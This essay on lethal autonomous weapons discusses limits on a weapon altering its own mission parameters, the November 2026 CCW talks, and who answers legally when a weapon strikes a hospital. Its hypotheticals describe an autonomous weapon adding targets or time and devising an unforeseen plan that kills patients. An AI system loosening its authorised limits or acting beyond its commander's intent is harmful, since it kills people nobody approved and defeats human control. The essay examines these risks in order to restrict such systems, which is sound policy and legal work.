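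| Search for an extra hour | Yes, unless she authorised it | The raid may be over, so a strike brings less advantage |
| Attack a new type of target, such as trucks | Yes | The trucks could belong to the hospital |

Whether she authorised the second adjustment depends on how she gave the order. If she ordered an attack on any air-defence radar, her order covers switching from one to another. If she had picked out one particular radar, an identical one across the road would be a new target.

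The boundary of a target type can also be unclear. In ordinary language, a new enemy radar with unfamiliar pulses belongs to the type the commander named, but it does not match the weapon's stored profile. The safer view is that she authorised attacks only on targets that match the profile, because that is what the engineers tested.

An extra hour raises the chance of at least one problem from 18% to 26%, at the illustrative rate of one problem an hour in every 1,000 square kilometres. What the commander knew about the first two hours, such as when the raid would end or when a nearby factory would change shifts, does not cover the third. If the weapon has a link and can send a request for more time, her approval is meaningful only if she considers these things again. A message that reads "No target found. Extend?" makes it easy for her to approve without doing so.

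The table also shows that the rule covers little. The strike in the hospital courtyard is within every limit the commander set, so a ban on changing those limits would not prevent it.

### Tightening the limits

A weapon that recognises the hospital and aborts has also, in a sense, changed its mission, because it stops searching after 70 minutes when the commander gave it two hours. A ban on modifying mission parameters, read literally, might forbid this. That would be absurd, since the December text included self-deactivation in the same list of measures. The sensible rule, like the bound on learning, allows only changes that restrict the weapon further. It may narrow its search area, require more evidence or abort, but it may never add a place, an hour or a kind of target to what the commander authorised.

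Even under the one-way rule, a weapon that tightens one of its own limits can end up making a strike that it would otherwise have put off and might never have made. In the earlier example with a penalty of 50 for a wrongful hit, striking immediately scored 4, waiting scored 5.4 and going home scored 0, so the weapon waited. Now suppose it detects bad weather coming and, as a precaution, cuts its remaining search time to zero. It can no longer wait, so it strikes, because 4 is more than 0. A designer who lets a weapon shorten its own mission should therefore also make it go home when the shortened time runs out, whatever the score.

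Aborting an attack can also cause harm. A drone that breaks off still carries explosives and has to come down somewhere. If it disarms itself and falls on a street, it can kill people, and if it flies home, it may lead the enemy to the launch site. If the commander is counting on it to destroy a radar before a raid, her own pilots may die because the radar is still working. And once the enemy learns what makes the weapon abort, they will deliberately create those conditions.

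These drawbacks are reasons to test how often a weapon aborts and to choose in advance where it goes when it does. Loosening is still more serious than tightening, because a weapon that wrongly adds a target may kill people whom the commander never considered. If it wrongly spares a radar, she has a military problem that she can try to solve another way, and she had to allow for failure anyway, since any weapon can miss.

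It is harder to decide whether a weapon should be able to lift a restriction it has placed on itself. Suppose the weapon rules out the courtyard because of the hospital, then reclassifies the building as a warehouse. The one-way rule allows it to return to the original limits, even though the earlier evidence of a hospital still exists. A stricter version would let only a human lift such a restriction. This would prevent some lawful strikes, but it would also remove one way for an enemy or a software fault to make the weapon drop the restriction.

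### The Review Conference of November 2026

States could have turned rules of this kind into law at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November, but they agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). JURIST reports that the GGE will draft it during 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be a binding protocol.

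Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

Løvold, who campaigns for a treaty, describes how the mandate was weakened overnight. A "framework protocol" became a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one with binding and non-binding "elements". At about two in the morning the text still referred to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three that phrase and the word "negotiate" were gone, after Russia reportedly objected to both.

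The main states had set out their positions beforehand:

- Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that human control is important but that each state should choose its form, according to a United Nations transcript. It saw no convincing case for new prohibitions.
- The United States favoured voluntary norms. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a report in the *Guardian*, describes Washington as largely content to let each state impose its own controls in line with the law of war.
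- Israel also opposed a timetable for a binding instrument, by the same account.
- Turkey said on 4 September that the GGE's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.
- China supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone.
- Britain wanted a new mandate that built on the September report and kept the consensus behind it. It did not join the 50 states that called in October for a strict negotiating mandate.
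- France and Germany did join them. That group wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of the year.

Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Human Rights Watch had been fairly optimistic in September, judging in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the GGE's report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Any delegation can propose the rule on mission parameters again in 2027, but a single delegation can block it.

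## Who answers for a choice nobody foresaw

Suppose the commander launches a version of the radar weapon that makes its own plans, and it finds the radar in the hospital courtyard. Tall trees block a direct dive. The software calculates that exploding against the hospital's east wing would bring the wall down on the radar, so the weapon flies into the wing. The falling wall crushes the radar and kills 40 patients. The weapon stayed within every limit she had set, and no engineer, reviewer or officer had imagined such a plan.

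The commander, her superiors, the weapon's developers and the state might all have to answer for the deaths. A criminal court can convict a person only if she is personally guilty, but a state can owe compensation even if nobody is guilty.

### What the commander intended and knew

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires both intent and knowledge for a conviction unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends her conduct if she means to engage in it. She intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course.

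The commander meant to launch the weapon, but the war crime of attacking a hospital requires intentionally directing the attack at one. She was aiming at radars in a place where her map showed a warehouse. The war crime of launching a disproportionate attack requires knowing that the attack would cause clearly excessive harm, and she did not know that. The ICC would almost certainly acquit her of both.

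The cases are harder when she knew there was some risk. In 2014, when the ICC convicted the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga, the judges read Article 30 as requiring virtual certainty about a consequence. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) takes the case to confirm that neither recklessness nor *dolus eventualis* is enough. Recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk. *Dolus eventualis*, a concept from continental European law, means foreseeing a possible harm and accepting it.

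The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required less. It applied Additional Protocol I, which punishes people who "wilfully" attack civilians, and its appeals judges held that this includes recklessness but not mere negligence. According to passages collected by the Case Matrix Network, the trial judges in the Stanislav Galić case also asked whether the attacker "should have been aware" that the victims were civilians, which comes close to negligence.

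| What the commander believed at launch | ICC, on the Katanga reading | Yugoslavia tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon will hit a hospital, as she wants | Enough | Enough |
| The weapon will almost certainly hit a hospital | Enough | Enough |
| There is a serious risk, which she takes without good reason | Not enough | Enough |
| Nothing, though a careful officer would have seen the risk | Not enough | Generally not enough |

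Lawyers still disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021) examines the tribunal's judgments on the question and describes it as unsettled. One argument for punishing recklessness is that a soldier who shoots at a figure without caring whether it is a child seems to deserve punishment. Opponents worry that, because war constantly puts civilians at risk, a court using hindsight might treat ordinary military risks as crimes.

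Marta Bo's *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) applies these standards to attacks with semi-autonomous weapons or AI targeting aids. She argues that the crime of attacking civilians should cover people who knowingly accept the risk of killing them. But she concludes that this would help only in specific circumstances. Working with a machine changes what people are aware of when they act, and in most cases they would not meet even the lower standard.

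Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and an officer who has watched the weapon perform well 50 times may not be aware of any. This requirement gives officers a reason not to read the test reports, because those who read them are easier to convict. Many national courts limit the problem by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

An operator may also learn of the danger only after launch. Suppose she has a working video link, sees the weapon turn towards the wing and does nothing. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that people can apparently commit a crime by omission only if the law defines the crime by its result. The crimes in Additional Protocol I require death or serious injury, so her failure to act might fit them. The Rome Statute's crimes consist of directing or launching an attack, which is harder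 to do by omission.

### One hospital or some hospital

The commander's responsibility should depend on whether she foresaw that the weapon might make some unlawful strike, and on how likely she thought that was. Failing to foresee this particular plan should not excuse her, just as not knowing whom he will hit does not excuse a man who fires into a crowd.

Suppose she has read test reports showing that 5% of missions over towns end with a strike on a protected building. If she launches one weapon, 5% is far from virtual certainty, though the Yugoslavia tribunal might have called the launch reckless. If she launches 100 in one night, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one such strike is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, and the expected number is five. She is then virtually certain that the weapons will hit at least one protected building, even though she cannot say which.

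The ICRC accepts that attackers may count the military advantage of an attack as a whole. If the commander counts the advantage of all 100 launches together, she should also count their harm together, even though her lawyer could argue that each launch is a separate attack with a 5% risk.

Near certainty that something will go wrong cannot by itself make a commander guilty, because every general in a long artillery war knows that some shells will kill civilians. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the expected harm was clearly excessive. But the commander could no longer defend herself by saying that nobody could have predicted a falling wall.

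### Her superiors

Prosecutors might prefer Article 28 of the Rome Statute, on command responsibility, because it requires less knowledge. It covers crimes committed by forces under a military commander's effective control as a result of her failure to control them properly. She is responsible if she knew, or should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit such crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, repress them, or report them for investigation.

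Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, superiors can be responsible for crimes that other people commit, and a crime requires a guilty mind. The weapon has no intent or knowledge in the legal sense, so it committed no crime that a commander could have failed to prevent. The ICC's judges could not easily extend the rule to treat the weapon as a subordinate, because Article 22 requires them to interpret crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy.

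Article 28 still applies to the people involved in using the weapon. If the commander launched it knowing that it would cause clearly excessive harm, she committed a crime, and her general may be responsible if he should have known and did nothing. If she committed no crime, he is not responsible for her actions under Article 28, which covers only crimes committed by subordinates.

States could fill this gap with a separate offence of failing to supervise an autonomous weapon. Most of a superior's duties regarding subordinates would apply easily to the weapon. He could prevent unlawful strikes by restricting where it flies, and report any that occur. He could not punish the weapon, but he could take the whole model out of service after its first unlawful strike.

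### The developers

An engineer who deliberately built a weapon to attack hospitals could be guilty of a crime. One who made an ordinary mistake is less likely to be, because she may have finished her work years before the war, and under Article 25 a person who helps with a crime is usually guilty only if she acted for the purpose of facilitating it.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks it is fair to blame a weapon's developers only if they were negligent. He adds in *Killer Robots* (2007) that if they warn buyers that the weapon may attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle anyway. This seems right for a specific warning, such as "do not use within a kilometre of a civilian airport", but a general notice that the weapon may behave unexpectedly should not shift responsibility, since it gives the commander nothing to act on.

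Victims could try to sue the manufacturer instead. In *Mind the Gap*, Human Rights Watch (2015) concluded that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability for people involved with fully autonomous weapons. One obstacle in the United States is a 1988 Supreme Court ruling in a case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash because his escape hatch opened outwards. The Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

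A weapon that makes its own plans might weaken that defence. The government can approve the design of a hatch, but if the specification requires only that the weapon find a way to destroy radars, it is doubtful that anyone approved knocking down a hospital wing.

### The state

A state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation where appropriate. This includes what soldiers do when they disobey orders, and nobody has to prove that any of them committed a crime.

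The commander who launches the weapon is a member of the armed forces, so her launch is an act of the state, whether or not the weapon itself counts as a member. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, therefore approaches military AI through the responsibility of states, and writes that autonomous weapons "would ostensibly produce" a responsibility gap. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, examine the responsibility of both states and individuals. State responsibility can cover failures too minor or too scattered to make any one person a criminal.

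But a state is still responsible only if it breached an obligation, and the main duties in attack depend on what attackers could expect and what precautions were feasible. If a newer map showed the hospital and nobody checked it, the state probably failed to take a feasible precaution. If no map showed it and the weapon had passed every sensible test, the state may have breached no obligation and may owe the families nothing.

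Even when victims have a good claim, they can rarely bring it themselves. Foreign states are usually immune in national courts, so the families depend on their own government to press the case. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

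### The responsibility-gap argument

Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004) starts from the idea that responsibility requires control. A manufacturer passes control of a machine to its operator through the operating manual, which sets out what the machine will do. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down his house is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because users do not normally expect candles to explode.

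Machines that learn in use do not fit this scheme. In one of Matthias's examples, a Mars vehicle records which kinds of ground were easy to cross and later drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there, and the programmer's method was sound, but the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias adds that a machine learning by trial and error must make errors, so its designer has to permit them. The radar weapon did not need to learn to compose its plan, but its manual could not have listed that plan either.

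Sparrow imagines a more extreme case, in which an intelligent aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because guarding them would cost too much. He considers the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine, and finds that none of them can fairly take the blame. Punishing a machine would require that it could suffer in a way that moved people to sympathy. Applied to the hospital, the argument runs roughly as follows:

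1. Nobody controlled the choice to bring down the wing, and nobody could have foreseen it.
2. It is fair to blame people only for what they controlled or could have foreseen.
3. Nobody can meaningfully blame or punish a machine.
4. So there is nobody whom it would be fair to blame for the patients' deaths.

Matthias thinks that society cannot give up such machines and must change how it assigns responsibility. Sparrow adds the premise that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. If no one is responsible, he says, an army treats its enemies like vermin. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because it is unfair either to the victims or to the officer who takes the blame.

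### Blame for the launch

The first premise is true of the falling wall but may be false of unlawful strikes in general. Matthias considers something like this reply in a footnote and rejects it. He says that even if 97% of learning lifts work almost perfectly, that statistic does not rule out errors and so does not help to assign responsibility. But a statistic can help to assign responsibility. A drunk driver knows only that drinking makes a crash more likely, and people blame him for driving even though he could not foresee which child would step into the road.

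Sparrow accepts that an officer who fires long-range artillery answers for stray shells. He thinks autonomous weapons are different, because orders influence their actions without determining them, and he compares them to child soldiers, who can make choices but cannot bear full responsibility for them. But the comparison arguably supports holding the officer who launches such a weapon responsible too. The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to use children under 15 in hostilities, and in 2012 the ICC convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of it. The prosecutor did not have to show that Lubanga foresaw what any particular child would do. States could make it a crime to launch an autonomous weapon near civilians without adequate evidence of how it behaves there.

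This reply does not cover a reasonable launch. A commander who had good evidence and took every precaution is not to blame for the deaths. But people already die in war without anyone being criminally responsible. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and attacked it, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, and said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional.

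Sparrow allows for accidents but objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible, so his objection depends heavily on how often a bad strike would follow a blameless launch. Heller treats accountability gaps for targeting mistakes as inevitable, but Bo (2025) disputes this in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. Truly blameless disasters should be rare if armies test their weapons properly and restrict their use. Armies that launch poorly understood weapons and then call every disaster unforeseeable have created the accountability gap themselves.

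### Duties assigned beforehand

Armies can reduce the number of disasters for which no one can be blamed by deciding before launch who must check what. An investigator can then look for someone who failed in that duty, instead of trying to prove that someone foresaw the weapon's plan.

| Duty | Who might hold it | What a breach would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the map of protected sites current | Intelligence officer | The hospital had been on a public list for six months |
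| Test what the weapon does when something blocks its dive | Test director | No trial put a building or trees in the way |
| Limit where the army may use the weapon | Legal reviewer | The approval covered towns, but all the tests were in open country |
| Match the mission to the approval | Commander | She launched over a town despite a restriction |
| Keep records of each flight | Unit commander | Nobody can reconstruct why the weapon chose the wing |

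Dividing the work can also mean that each person makes only a small mistake. A criminal court cannot add five people's carelessness together to convict one of them of a war crime, although the state may still be responsible for the combined failure. Military discipline can deal with the smaller faults, but the families of the 40 people killed may feel that a reprimand for an old map is inadequate.

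In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the weapon does. Victims' families would then know whom to hold responsible, and a general who had to sign for each weapon would probably insist on narrow limits. However, agreeing to take the blame would not make the general guilty of a crime, so no fair court could imprison him. His promise could still lead to other consequences, such as resignation or a public apology.

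### War torts

Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, warns that autonomous weapons may sink a cruise ship or shoot down a passenger jet without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. She argues that no one can or should be criminally liable in such a case, and proposes compensation through international "war torts" instead. These are based on tort law, the part of domestic law that makes people pay for injuries they cause even if they committed no crime. Tort law developed greatly when factories and railways began injuring people, and Crootof wants war torts to do the same job for autonomous weapons.

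Under strict liability, a form of tort law, the families would have to prove only that the state's weapon caused the deaths, not who should have checked the map. Crootof presents war torts as a complement to criminal law, so a reckless commander could still go to prison.

In a later article of the same name, Crootof (2022) goes further and argues that the law of war has a built-in accountability gap for civilians, because nobody is liable for lawful but unintended harm, whether or not an autonomous weapon caused it. This addresses an objection to the earlier proposal, which would have compensated a family if software misidentified their house but not if a tired pilot did.

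Liability could also encourage states to buy safer weapons, if the payments were large enough. Suppose each launch has a 1% chance of killing 40 patients, and a better communications link, costing $10,000 a launch, would halve that chance. After Kunduz, the United States paid about $6,000 for each person killed. At that rate, the link would save an average of only $1,200 a launch, so an army concerned only with money would not buy it. The settlement over the Iranian airliner provided $300,000 for each victim who had been earning a wage, and at that rate the link would save an average of $60,000 a launch.

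Critics can object that a rich state might treat compensation as a fee for killing civilians. Sparrow would also say that the relatives deserve to know who was responsible and why, even if they are paid. A war-torts system could partly meet this objection by requiring the state to publish its investigators' findings. States would also have to agree to the system, which would be difficult when they cannot even agree to negotiate binding rules on the weapons.

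### Accountability in the GGE's report

The CCW GGE on LAWS has agreed since 2019 that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Its draft rolling text of December 2025 applied this principle to states, parties to a conflict and individuals "at all times", throughout a weapon's life cycle. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the principle in *Box V* (2026), a statement to the March session.

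The draft also said that states must ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command, and should support this with understandable controls, guidance and training. It also required them to suppress violations and to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the law.

On 3 September, the day before the group adopted its report, Armenia welcomed the fact that the revised draft kept human responsibility, accountability and a responsible chain of command, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The chair had just amended several later paragraphs to allow for states' differing obligations, and delegations made more changes that night. The general principle very probably survived in the September report, since it repeats what the group had long accepted, but the December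 details are weaker evidence of what states adopted. Turkey also stated for the record that the report's elements create no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript.

The principle rules out blaming the weapon but does not determine which human should answer for it. The accountability part of the December draft also did not mention compensation. It provided for internal investigations, so the army that launched the weapon would have investigated the collapse of the east wing, with no stated duty to tell the patients' families what it found.
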